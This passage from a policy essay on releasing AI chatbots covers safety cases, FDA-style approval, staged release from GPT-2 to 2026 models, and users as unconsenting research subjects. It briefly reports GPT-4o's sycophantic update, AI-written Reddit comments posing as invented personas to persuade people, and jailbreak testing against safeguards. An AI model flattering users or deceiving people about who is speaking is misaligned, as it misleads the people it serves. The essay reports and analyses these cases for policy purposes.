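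For a chatbot, the main claim might be that releasing it will not significantly help an untrained person make a biological weapon. The company would break this into smaller claims about what the model knows, which requests its filters block and how fast staff would notice an evasion, and support each with test results. *Safety Cases*, a 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and three colleagues, describes four main arguments a developer could make. The developer could argue that the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, or that the model can be trusted not to cause one even if it could. For much more powerful systems, the developer might defer to AI advisers that had proved credible. The argument from inability is the simplest to make, but it stops working as models improve, and the other arguments are harder to test.

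Safety cases can also become paperwork for a decision already made. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the key dangers. The people responsible for the safety case tended to assume that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades.

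### Evidence that a product works

Congress's 1962 requirement that a drug must work has an equivalent in AI. In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Deborah Raji and three colleagues argued that people who debate the ethics of AI products too often assume that the products do what their makers claim, when many don't and harm people for that reason alone.

Raji and colleagues sorted these failures by cause. Some products attempt an impossible task, such as telling from a face whether somebody is a criminal. Others have design faults or lack basic safety features. Some work in tests but fail in real conditions, and sellers exaggerate or misdescribe what some products can do. The researchers wanted regulators to use existing tools, such as consumer protection and product liability law, and to stop assuming by default that the technology works.

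Meta's Galactica fits the last group because it couldn't do what Meta advertised. The criticism has weakened for chatbots in general, because they plainly do many useful things, but it still applies to particular claims. A company that recommends its chatbot for health advice or legal research could reasonably be required to show that the chatbot gives good advice on those subjects, however well it scores on mathematics questions.

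### An FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined approval before release in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as minimum experiments plus a government licence that depends on the results. A regulator would decide which experiments developers of the most advanced models had to run. The burden of proof would fall on the developers, because they couldn't release a model without the licence. By July 2026 the US government was in effect deciding on some releases, as Platformer noted in *OpenAI's big launch — and bigger departure*. A formal system, however, would need published standards of evidence.

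Carpenter and Ezell doubted that a simple copy of the FDA would work for AI. A drug is a fixed chemical, while a developer can retrain a model or connect it to new tools, so it is hard to say what the regulator has approved. Some harms from AI are so uncertain that nobody can put a sensible probability on them. Harm can also spread beyond a model's users, whereas most drug side effects affect only the patient. And several companies may share responsibility for one product, with one training the model, another adapting it and a third selling it.

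The two researchers suggested that governments might overcome some of these problems by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving testing methods. This is sensible advice, but it is awkward for anyone who wants to start requiring proof of safety before release. If the tests are too poor to justify a licence, the regulator must either keep every advanced model off the market or approve models on evidence it doesn't trust.

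### Objections to waiting

Safety cases and drug licences refer to a stated use, and a chatbot doesn't have one. People use the same program to plan a holiday, discuss a divorce and write code. Drug regulators cope with a mild version of this problem. David Radley and colleagues estimated in 2006 that about a fifth of US prescriptions for common drugs were for uses the FDA hadn't approved. But a doctor chooses those uses, whereas people generally decide how to use a chatbot without an expert's help.

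The objection rules out certifying a chatbot as safe for everything, but a regulator could still require evidence about particular disasters, such as help with biological weapons, or about uses the company advertises. OpenAI's launch-blocking tests already work roughly this way. Unusual everyday harms would get through, and a company would still have to learn about those from use.

Delay can also harm people. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman found that the number of new drugs had fallen by more than half after the 1962 law, and he judged that the law had cost patients more than it saved them. In 1988 AIDS activists protested at the FDA's headquarters because people were dying while they waited for treatments. But delay had earlier protected Americans from thalidomide, which the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve because the evidence of its safety was too weak. The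 drug caused birth defects in more than 10,000 babies worldwide. Only 17 known cases were in the United States, even though the manufacturer had sent pills to more than 1,000 American doctors, supposedly for a trial.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what people have in the meantime. An AIDS patient in 1988 had few alternatives, but most people waiting for a new chatbot can use the previous one, so they miss only the improvement. If the improvement is worth one unit of benefit a month, a three-month delay loses three units. If the delay might catch a fault that would do 1,000 units of harm, it is worthwhile when it has more than a 0.3% chance of preventing that harm. For a minor upgrade with no plausible severe fault, the same calculation supports release.

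Delay is harder to justify if the model protects people. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, called for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere", according to Common Dreams. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, agreed that powerful AI would be necessary for defence but warned against making this "an excuse for recklessness". Defenders' needs are a good reason to give them a model early, but a much weaker reason to release it publicly on the same day, when attackers would get it too.

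One objection to holding a model back is that rivals may release theirs anyway. Reason's *How to Make Sure AI Doesn't Spy on Us* (2026) argues similarly that a moratorium would give America's geopolitical rivals "a dangerous advantage". That is a reason to keep developing AI, but a country doesn't need to offer a model to the public to use it for defence. Commercial rivals are a more serious problem for a company that waits alone, because it loses customers to competitors that may be less careful, and the public faces the danger regardless. A rule for every company selling in the same country would largely solve this, as drug law does for medicines, but it couldn't stop people from downloading a model whose weights someone had published abroad.

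A final objection is that withholding a release may come too late. A company's own staff and software can give a model access to important systems long before the public sees it. The failures OpenAI found in its long-running model, for example, came up during internal use. People outside the company can also be at risk without using a chatbot. "I will celebrate when they stop putting my life at risk," responded David Krueger, founder of the advocacy group Evitable and one of Clymer's co-authors, after OpenAI disclosed one incident.

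This objection counts against relying on release as the only checkpoint, and Robinson would presumably agree, since he wanted new science before companies build much more capable systems. Nuclear regulation offers an example of an earlier checkpoint. Under the traditional American procedure, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Lawmakers have been more modest with AI. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress, includes reporting on the risks of models in internal use, according to thezvi in *AI #179 Part 2*. A report may reveal a danger earlier, but a company that only has to file one can start using the model without waiting for approval.

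## The case for widening access in steps

A developer can usually let some people use a model before others, which is the idea behind staged release. Release therefore doesn't have to be the single decision assumed in the arguments for early release and for holding back.

Widening access in steps can reduce the number of people a fault harms. Suppose a chatbot will have 100 million users and has a fault that seriously harms one in 10,000 of them. If the company releases it to everybody at once, the fault harms about 10,000 people. If the company starts with 100,000 users, the fault harms about ten, and nobody else if the company fixes it before adding more. If the company doesn't notice the fault and keeps widening access, it still harms about 10,000 people, but over a longer time. Releasing in steps therefore helps only if the first users run into the same faults as later ones and somebody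 acts on the results.

### From staff only to downloadable weights

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, arranged the options for releasing a model on a six-level scale. At the first level, nobody outside the developer can use the model. The next four levels are gradual or staged release, hosted access through a website or app, access through an API, and downloadable weights. At the last level, the system is fully open, with its training data and code public too. Solaiman treated gating, where the developer selects who gets access, as a separate choice that can apply to both hosted and downloadable models. More open releases let outsiders study a model more thoroughly but make misuse harder for the developer to control.

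For a chatbot, the choices are somewhat finer:

| Who gets access | Who is exposed | What the developer can learn | Can it withdraw access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | Employees, and anyone affected by what the model does on company systems | Obvious faults, usefulness at work | Yes |
| Invited experts | A small number of specialists | Dangerous abilities, ways round the safeguards | Yes |
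| Paying partners | The partners' staff and often their customers | Performance in real work, some kinds of misuse | Yes, though partners' products may stop working |
| Opt-in testers | Volunteers who know they are testing | Detailed complaints, unexpected uses | Yes |
| A small random share of users | Ordinary users, who may not know | How typical users respond, common faults | Yes |
| Everyone | The whole public, including children and people in distress | Rare faults, organised misuse, social effects | Yes, but many effects remain |
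| Anyone who downloads the weights | The public, and people targeted with altered copies | Results that outsiders publish, little about private use | No |

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) later pointed out in *Beyond Release* that people can't necessarily use a model just because it is available. They may lack the money, the technical skill or a version in their language. The chips needed to run the largest version of Llama 3.1, a downloadable model from Meta, cost at least $200,000. People with no technical training, including malicious ones, can use a hosted model through a simple chat page, so a hosted chatbot can reach far more people than a model whose weights are public.

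The number of people who can run a model can grow as hardware gets cheaper and programmers learn to compress models. Some small models trained to imitate DeepSeek's reasoning model already ran on a personal computer in early 2025. A developer that publishes weights because few people can run them is also deciding for later years, when many more people may be able to.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 is the best-documented example of a staged release. GPT-2 was a language model that continued a piece of text, and OpenAI built it in four sizes, measured by number of parameters, or weights. It published the smallest, with 124 million parameters, in February, followed by versions with 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November. Anyone could download each version once it was out, so the stages limited how capable the available model was, not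 who could use it.

Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) write in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that the company feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. The company planned to use what it learned from each version to decide what to do with the next.

Between stages, OpenAI gave four research groups access to the larger models, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface. Researchers at Cornell University studied whether readers believed GPT-2's text, and a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute studied how terrorists might use the model. Researchers at the University of Oregon examined bias, and a group at the University of Texas at Austin examined whether software could detect the model's writing after the model had been trained further. OpenAI's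 staff monitored websites and forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate campaigns.

OpenAI reported in August that the Cornell researchers had found 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from *The New York Times*. A person had picked the better samples, as a propagandist might. In a later test without hand-picking, the three larger models scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest. OpenAI took the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model, but most of the rise came from the 774-million-parameter model, which it had already released. A company that compares each version only with the previous one can approve many small increases without ever deciding whether the total is acceptable.

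The Middlebury researchers trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, Marxist, jihadist and anarchist writing, and showed that it could produce propaganda for each ideology. OpenAI built a detector that identified text from the largest model about 95% of the time, but thought this rate was too low for the detector to be used on its own. If one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine posts, people wrote about five in six of the posts it flags.

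OpenAI's monitoring found some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but no code for doing so and no actual misuse. The people discussing it seemed to have little technical skill and to have become interested through press coverage. The company admitted that it would probably not detect misuse by a capable criminal group or a government.

The main criticism was that others could copy the model anyway. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish a copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Students at Brown University did publish one, partly to show that they could. Solaiman, Brundage and their co-authors conceded that secrecy was no longer a valid strategy, since OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version. By November other developers had released larger models, and OpenAI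 said it was completing its staged release to give the field a full test case.

The critics were right that the last stage of GPT-2's release can hardly have protected anyone, but their objection is weaker for the earlier stages. Copying GPT-2 took time, and some of the groups able to do it, including Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI, also held back their larger models. The delay gave OpenAI and its partners several months to study the risks and build a detector. No one can tell whether it prevented any harm, because GPT-2 still needed a lot of human help to write convincing messages and may not have been worth misusing.

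### GPT-3 and AI Test Kitchen

With GPT-3, OpenAI staged the audience instead, starting with a private beta and keeping a waiting list until November 2021.

Even so, the beta reached many more people than the developers OpenAI had selected. One early customer was Latitude, the maker of *AI Dungeon*, a game in which the model continues whatever story a player begins. In 2021 OpenAI learned that some players were getting the game to produce sexual stories about children. Latitude introduced a filter at OpenAI's request, but the filter also blocked innocent stories and angered many players. OpenAI could insist on a change because it hosted the model. But it had chosen Latitude, not the players, so a list of approved partners is a poor measure of who is taking part in a trial.

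Google was more cautious with AI Test Kitchen, an app it opened to small groups of people in the United States in August 2022. Users could try LaMDA 2, Google's conversational model, but only in three demonstrations. The model described an imaginary place in one, broke a goal into smaller tasks in another, and tried to keep a conversation on the subject of dogs in the third. Staff had tested the app first, and users could report bad replies.

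These limits reduced the danger, but they also limited what Google could learn. People who can talk to a chatbot only about dogs won't show a company how they would use it for medical advice. Google's next chatbot, Bard, had no such restriction. Google gave it to trusted testers in February 2023, opened a waiting list in the United States and Britain in March, and dropped the list in May as it expanded to about 180 countries. Some 80,000 employees had tried Bard before the waiting list opened, which was a large group but one made up entirely of people who worked for a technology company.

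### The promised alpha phase

After withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI said in May 2025 that it would "in some cases" add an opt-in "alpha" phase in which users could give direct feedback before launch. It is unclear whether the company has done this.

OpenAI was already familiar with opt-in testing. In 2024 it prepared a limited alpha of ChatGPT's advanced voice mode, in which it would record audio and video from people who accepted and use the recordings for evaluation and training, according to TestingCatalog's *Here is what to expect from the limited alpha*. In September 2025 some users briefly saw a menu of "alpha models" in ChatGPT with two experimental versions of its agent, though TestingCatalog thought OpenAI had shown it by accident. OpenAI's 2026 help page, *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna*, mentions organisations that had "alpha access" earlier. None of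 these examples shows OpenAI inviting ordinary users to try a new personality before releasing it to everyone, which would have been the natural response to the GPT-4o episode.

### Selected organisations first

In 2026, developers initially offered several of their strongest models to organisations rather than individuals. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave it only to selected organisations, because it could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The first group had nearly 50 partners, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, Anthropic later invited about 150 more, including water, power and healthcare providers, which had to meet its security requirements. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of these partners could affect more than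 100 million people.

The main purpose was to let defenders repair their software before attackers had a similar tool. This is a stronger reason for staging than finding a chatbot's everyday faults, because early users benefit more than they would if everyone got access at once. Staging also gives the developer a good deal of power. Solaiman warned in 2023 that a company deciding who gets access still concentrates power, and Anthropic's first choices included some of the world's richest companies.

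In June, Anthropic released a newer model in two forms. Everyone could use Claude Fable 5, in which separate AI systems called classifiers spotted risky requests on subjects such as hacking or biology and passed them to a weaker model. Vetted partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards removed. The classifiers intervened in fewer than 5% of sessions, so most people got nearly the full model. This arrangement continued with the next versions. By November, organisations could apply for Mythos 5.2 through verification programmes for cybersecurity and life sciences, according to TrustList's directory entry *Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

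OpenAI began its GPT-5.6 preview in June with roughly 20 customers approved by the US government, according to the Los Angeles Times article *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). Individuals could not apply, and the model was not available in ChatGPT. Such a preview can show a good deal about how a model handles coding or cybersecurity, but very little about how a chatbot treats a lonely teenager.

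### The people missing from early stages

The same difficulty affects most forms of staging. Early users tend to be specialists, employees or enthusiasts. They know that the model makes mistakes, and many use it for work. Children, people in a mental health crisis and people who have barely heard of AI mostly arrive later. If a fault appears only in conversations with children, a trial without children will miss it, however large the trial is.

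*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) suggested letting a neutral board choose who gets early access, so that the trial covers a wider range of uses. Outside auditors would also have less reason to fear losing access for publishing unflattering results. A board would probably improve coverage of neglected languages and professions. It would help less with the people most at risk, since it could hardly recruit suicidal people to find out whether a chatbot makes them worse.

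A random share of users contains every kind of user in roughly the right proportion. But it exposes vulnerable people from the start, and it may not be small, since 1% of 100 million users is a million people. The company also has to measure the right thing. OpenAI's small trial of the GPT-4o update looked good because participants liked it, but that didn't show the update was ready for release.

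A company could combine these steps by starting with experts, continuing with informed adult volunteers, and moving to a random share of users only after it has tests for the harms it most fears. It could keep children out until late in the process, though it would need a way to tell who is a child.

### Stages that somebody can stop

A stage also has to last long enough for problems to appear. OpenAI rolled out its GPT-4o update over two days, finishing on a Friday. The short rollout may have protected the servers, but it did little for users, because everyone already had the update by Sunday, when it was clear that something was wrong.

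GPT-6 Astra was released at a similar pace. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI said that some cybersecurity customers would get it that day and other paying customers later (The Straits Times, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). The next day it began reaching business customers and subscribers on the $100 and $200 monthly plans (Hall, 2026, *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra*). One day is too short to learn much from the first group, so the safety case had to rely almost entirely on earlier testing. Companies also stage releases for reasons unrelated to safety. Anthropic planned to include Fable 5 in its subscriptions for about two weeks, then charge extra until the company had more computing capacity.

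It helps to say in advance what result would stop the next stage. In August 2019 OpenAI said that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version might change its plan to release the largest GPT-2, but it set no threshold. Anthropic promised not to release Mythos-level abilities widely until it had "highly robust safeguards". Before launching Fable 5, it reported that outside testers in a bug bounty had spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method of getting round the safeguards for many different requests, but the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic released the model anyway, reasoning that it probably couldn't prevent every jailbreak but could make them take enough time and effort that it could catch them. That judgement is defensible, but Anthropic both wrote the condition and decided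 that it had met it.

### Steps that cannot be reversed

A developer can at least reverse its decision to release a hosted model. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline days after their release to comply with a government order. It later restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, according to a notice on Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* page, and made Fable 5 available again. Customers lost a tool they had begun to rely on, but Anthropic could stop all further use through its own servers.

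A developer can't take back a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In 2022, Stability AI planned to offer its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release. Solaiman noted that giving weights only to approved researchers is also unreliable, because any recipient can send them to somebody else. A developer that intends to publish weights should therefore widen access in steps while the model is still on its own servers, and protect the weights as if a leak would be the final release.

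Some steps can't be reversed even when the developer hosts the model. A rival with early access can collect the model's answers in bulk and use them to train its own model, a practice called distillation, and closing the trial will not remove the resulting copy. Anthropic uses classifiers on Fable 5 to try to block distillation, partly because it fears that a copy would lack the original's safeguards.

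## The case that users are research subjects who have not consented

The arguments so far weigh the harm a release might do against its benefits, but a fourth argument starts from users' rights. If a company releases a chatbot partly to find out what is wrong with it, its users are taking part in an experiment, and researchers normally need people's permission before experimenting on them. On this view, a company can wrong its users even if the chatbot never harms them.

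### Engineering as an experiment on society

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger argued something similar about engineering in general in their textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983. They described engineering as social experimentation, because engineers can't know everything a new technology will do before people start living with it, and they thought such experiments needed informed consent. Where engineers can't identify everyone affected, Martin and Schinzinger suggested publishing whatever a rational person would need to know. A group with similar interests and exposure to the risk would then consent on behalf of the rest.

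Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, agreed that new technologies are experiments but found consent too narrow a test. If everyone affected has to agree, one person can veto a technology that would benefit millions. If a majority of a representative group is enough, it is doubtful that this is still consent. And with a really new technology, the information a rational person would need to decide may not exist yet.

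Van de Poel therefore went back to four principles of medical ethics: avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice. He looked at how three codes of research ethics apply them, and drew up 16 conditions for technologies that society has little experience of using. ChatGPT clearly belonged in that category in November 2022. Thirteen of the conditions bear directly on its research preview:

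| Principle | Condition | ChatGPT's research preview | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding harm | There is no other reasonable way to learn about the risks | OpenAI could have run a larger closed trial first | Probably not |
| Avoiding harm | Somebody monitors the risks and protects privacy | Users could report bad answers, but staff could read their conversations | Partly |
| Avoiding harm | The experimenter can and will change or stop the experiment | OpenAI could close the service, but named no result that would make it do so | Able, but willingness unclear |
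| Avoiding harm | The experimenter contains risks as far as reasonably possible | A filter blocked some harmful text | Partly |
| Avoiding harm | The experiment grows in deliberate steps | A million people joined in five days | No |
| Doing good | It is reasonable to expect benefits to society | Customers had already found good uses for GPT-3 | Yes |
| Autonomy | People know about the experiment | OpenAI called it a preview and listed known faults | Partly |
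| Autonomy | A democratically legitimate body approves it | OpenAI decided alone | No |
| Autonomy | People can influence how it runs | Users could rate answers, but had no say in whether or how the trial went on | Barely |
| Autonomy | People can withdraw | Users could leave, but other people affected could not | For users only |
| Justice | Vulnerable people stay out, get extra protection or particularly benefit | OpenAI did not check ages | No |
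| Justice | Hazards and benefits fall fairly | Nobody measured who bore the risks | Cannot be judged |
| Justice | Harm is reversible, or the victims get compensation | OpenAI announced no compensation scheme | Mostly not |

The preview best meets the conditions that help a company learn, and it falls furthest short on those that require someone's permission. OpenAI hadn't expected so many users, which partly excuses the shortfall in the first week but not in the months that followed.

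A release that fails one of the conditions may still be justified, because *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* treats them as obligations that stronger moral reasons can override. Democratic approval is the most demanding condition. Hardly any consumer product has ever had it, and enforcing it literally would require officials to vote on every unusual app. It makes more sense for risks that people share, such as a model helping attackers break into hospitals, because nobody can avoid those risks by not signing up.

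### What informed consent requires

The main American rules for research on people are in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021). Their core is called the Common Rule because many federal agencies have adopted it. Researchers must ask people before the study starts, in language they can understand, and give them enough opportunity to think it over. They must begin with the main reasons for and against taking part, then explain the purpose of the research, how long it will last, which procedures are experimental, what risks they can foresee and who will see the records. If the risk is more than minimal, they must also explain whether injured participants will get treatment or compensation. People can refuse, or stop at any time, without a penalty.

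Accepting a chatbot's terms of service is quite different from consenting to research. The terms are a contract about matters such as payment, banned uses and disputes, and few people read them. A notice that answers may be wrong is more useful, but it covers only one risk. Users still don't learn from it that they may receive an experimental version, what the company hopes to learn from them or when the trial will end. Meta came closer to obtaining consent with BlenderBot 3 by requiring users to acknowledge that the bot was for research before they could start.

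Research consent forms and OpenAI's terms also treat liability in opposite ways. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids researchers to use a consent form that makes participants give up legal rights or releases anyone from liability for negligence. OpenAI's terms of March 2023 limited its liability to $100 or the amount the customer had paid in the previous 12 months, whichever was larger.

OpenAI has followed the research rules when it wanted to publish. For *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), the company and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a randomised trial to test whether a chatbot's voice and the type of conversation affected loneliness and emotional dependence. An outside review board approved the trial. Participants explicitly agreed to let the researchers analyse their conversations, and those who finished received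 $100. When OpenAI changes ChatGPT's personality for ordinary users, it may affect the same feelings in far more people without asking them.

The Common Rule also offers a partial answer to van de Poel's worry about unknown risks. Researchers can warn participants that a procedure may have unforeseeable risks, and promise to tell them about new findings that might change their minds about taking part. A chatbot company could likewise tell users that they have a trial version and what is new in it, and later tell them what went wrong. Sometimes a warning would spoil the test. For example, people may rate a friendlier chatbot differently if they know that friendliness is being tested. For such cases, *An Overview of Innovative Approaches to Support Timely and Agile Health Communication* suggests explaining the experiment to participants afterwards.

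### What users agree to when a company keeps their conversations

When ChatGPT launched, OpenAI told users that its trainers might review their conversations to improve the system, and asked them not to share sensitive information. In April 2023 it let users turn off their chat history, which also kept those conversations out of training. In August 2025 Anthropic began asking consumer users of its chatbot, Claude, whether it could train on their chats and keep them for up to five years, with the setting switched on by default.

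Such settings control only what happens to a conversation afterwards, so a user who turns training off can still receive an experimental version of the model. Permission to use conversations to improve a service is also broad enough to cover tests that nobody had invented when the user agreed. With deployment simulation, for example, someone who asks for advice about a divorce may unknowingly supply a test question for an unreleased model a year later.

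Medical researchers have a similar problem with stored blood samples and records. The Common Rule allows "broad consent" for these, in which people agree to future studies that nobody has designed yet. Researchers must still describe the types of research, what information they might share and how long they may keep it. They must also warn people that they may never hear about particular studies, including some they would have refused. If somebody says no, a review board can't overrule them later. A consent setting that is on by default falls well short of this standard, though a clearly explained choice that users make themselves could come fairly close.

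Withdrawal is never complete, however. A company can delete a conversation, but it can't easily remove what a model has already learned from it.

### People who can't consent, and people nobody asks

Children can't legally consent to research on their own. American researchers generally need a parent's permission as well as the agreement of any child old enough to give it, and face tighter limits on risk. ChatGPT's lack of an age check was one reason Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data in March 2023. OpenAI restored the service about a month later, after it began asking Italian users to confirm their age, but a 12-year-old can pass that check by entering a false birthday.

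Adults in a crisis are in some ways a harder case. They have the legal right to consent, but a person who is thinking about suicide is in no state to weigh up a notice about experimental software. The company also can't recognise such people until they start writing to the model, and turning them away then might leave them with nobody to talk to. Van de Poel's condition would allow a company to give them extra protection instead of excluding them, and for a general chatbot this is probably the only practical choice. The company could test the model on conversations about suicide and delusions before every release, and drop people who raise these subjects from its A/B tests.

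Some of the people affected never use the chatbot. It may falsely state that a real person committed a crime, or help a scammer write to a pensioner. A user's family may be harmed by its bad advice. None of these people accepted any terms of use, and they can't protect themselves by closing an account.

A company can't get individual consent from everyone its chatbot might make false statements about. For studies in which individual consent is impossible, *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) suggests getting consent from a community, publishing a notice, or asking an independent ethics board to waive consent. An independent board seems the most useful option for a chatbot, because no community represents all of those people.

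Non-users also have a reasonable claim to correction and compensation, even if they don't get a veto. Part of the Italian settlement recognised this. OpenAI gave people in Europe, including those who had never used ChatGPT, a way to object to the use of their personal data to train its models.

### Why research rules seldom apply

The Common Rule covers research that a federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates. The Conversation's *Facebook puts ethics of research by private companies in spotlight* noted that federal funding of the researchers' institution can matter too. The activity must also be a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". A company's self-funded A/B test of two versions of its own product usually falls outside the rule because it meets neither condition.

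Comparing two chatbot personalities would be research if a university scientist did it with a federal grant to learn how people become attached to machines. It would be product testing if a company did it to choose its default personality, even though the users would face the same risk.

The FDA uses a different definition, which according to Marshall University covers any experiment involving a "test article" and a human subject, whether or not its purpose is general knowledge. A test article is something like a drug or a medical device, so this definition doesn't help users of an ordinary chatbot. Maryland law goes further than most states' laws by applying the federal protections to research on people regardless of who funds it. Two Maryland law professors, James Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry, argued in 2014 that Facebook had broken this law.

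Even if the Common Rule did apply, companies wouldn't always need consent. A review board can waive it if the study involves no more risk than daily life, the researchers couldn't practicably do the study without the waiver, and the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare. A comparison of two button colours would easily qualify, but a comparison of two ways of talking to depressed people probably wouldn't. When the rule doesn't apply, users mainly lose an outside reviewer who can refuse the second kind of test.

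### Facebook, Koko and Zurich

In *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, Kramer, Guillory and Hancock (2014) described an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users. For a week in January 2012, Facebook showed some people fewer positive posts from their friends and showed others fewer negative ones. People who saw fewer positive posts then wrote more negatively, and people who saw fewer negative posts wrote more positively, though the difference was only around one word in 1,000.

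The researchers said that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. *Forbes* then found that Facebook had added the word "research" to the policy four months after the experiment. Cornell University, where one of the researchers worked, had decided that its review board didn't need to oversee the project, because Facebook had run the experiment for internal purposes. In a formal expression of concern, which Retraction Watch reproduced, the journal conceded that Facebook, as a private company, didn't have to follow the Common Rule, but worried that users had not had a proper chance to consent or opt out. Hallinan, Brubaker and Fiesler (2019), in *Unexpected expectations*, wrote that the public anger surprised the researchers, the journal and Facebook.

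Koko is a free service where people with mental health problems ask other users for support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced that Koko had used GPT-3 to help about 4,000 people. Users giving support could ask the model for a draft, then edit, send or reject it. They sent 30,000 messages this way in a few days before Koko ended the trial because it "felt kind of sterile", Morris told Gizmodo. Recipients rated these messages higher than ones people wrote alone, but Morris said the messages stopped working once recipients learned a machine had helped.

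That remark suggested that Koko had not told them about the feature. Morris then said that everyone had known about it, and that the messages carried the words "written in collaboration with Koko Bot", according to Gizmodo Australia. He also maintained that he didn't need consent, because this was a product feature and would have been exempt even as a university study. In *Hidden Use of ChatGPT in Online Mental Health Counseling Raises Ethical Concerns*, the medical ethicist Art Caplan said that people with mental health problems need clear consent, and that an independent committee should have reviewed the trial. Caplan's point holds even if Morris's later account is right. A label informs the recipient, but it is a poor substitute for asking beforehand, particularly when that person came for human support.

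In 2025 it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had spent four months testing whether AI could change people's minds on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue with them. The Decoder counted 1,783 AI-written comments. The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. iAfrica reported that the instructions for the AI falsely stated that users had "provided informed consent". According to a draft of the results, the AI was three to six times as persuasive as human commenters.

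The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify doing so. They said they had checked every comment for harm, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study unfeasible. The information scientist Casey Fiesler called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen", in a post quoted by Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

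### Why the university got the blame

Companies compare versions of their products on unsuspecting users all the time, and most of those tests cause no outcry. The stronger reaction to the Zurich experiment was partly justified, because the researchers lied about who was speaking and knowingly broke the rules of a community that other people had built. A company that tries two versions of its own chatbot usually does neither. The forum's moderators made a similar distinction, pointing out that OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without manipulating anybody.

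None of this explains why companies should need no review. Facebook tried to alter people's moods without telling them, even if it did not invent characters as the Zurich project did. An ethics committee at least reviewed the Zurich project, although the university told 404 Media that the committee's advice was not legally binding. The committee could promise to be stricter and to consult online communities in future, but most product tests have no such committee.

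Fiske and Hauser wrote in *Protecting human research participants in the age of big data* that companies' online experiments are ubiquitous and invisible, and that participants' only protection is use agreements they typically don't read. Critics can condemn only the tests they hear about, and they heard about Facebook's because the researchers published it. If companies conclude that publishing gets them into trouble, they will probably run the same tests and not publish the results. The Zurich study deserved its condemnation, but anyone who condemns it for lack of consent should also want companies to do more about consent.

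### Meyer's reply

The bioethicist Michelle Meyer (2015) argues almost the opposite, that it is sometimes more ethical to run an A/B test without consent than to impose version A on everyone because of a hunch. Collins, in *Please experiment on us*, quotes an article in which Meyer and the psychologist Christopher Chabris point out that Facebook's effects on people's moods were unknown when it started. Its launch was also an experiment, but it had no comparison group and did not cause similar alarm.

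*Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reports 16 studies of 5,873 people. In the first, a hospital director wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. Some participants read that the director had it printed on all doctors' badges, and others that he put it on posters. A third group read that he randomly assigned patients to one method or the other to see which worked better. On a five-point scale of appropriateness, the badges scored 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

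In comments from four of the studies, 18% of the people judging an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those judging a policy for everyone made that complaint, although the director hadn't mentioned asking those patients either. Healthcare workers showed the same pattern.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, suspected that people's apparent dislike of experiments was a statistical illusion. Suppose that 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts. An experiment that compares a dairy dessert with a peanut dessert will upset 60%, even if nobody minds experiments. When the researchers reanalysed seven of the scenarios to allow for this, they found that people had rated the experiments about as highly as whichever policy they liked less. The researchers thought Facebook's test angered people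 because it included something objectionable in itself.

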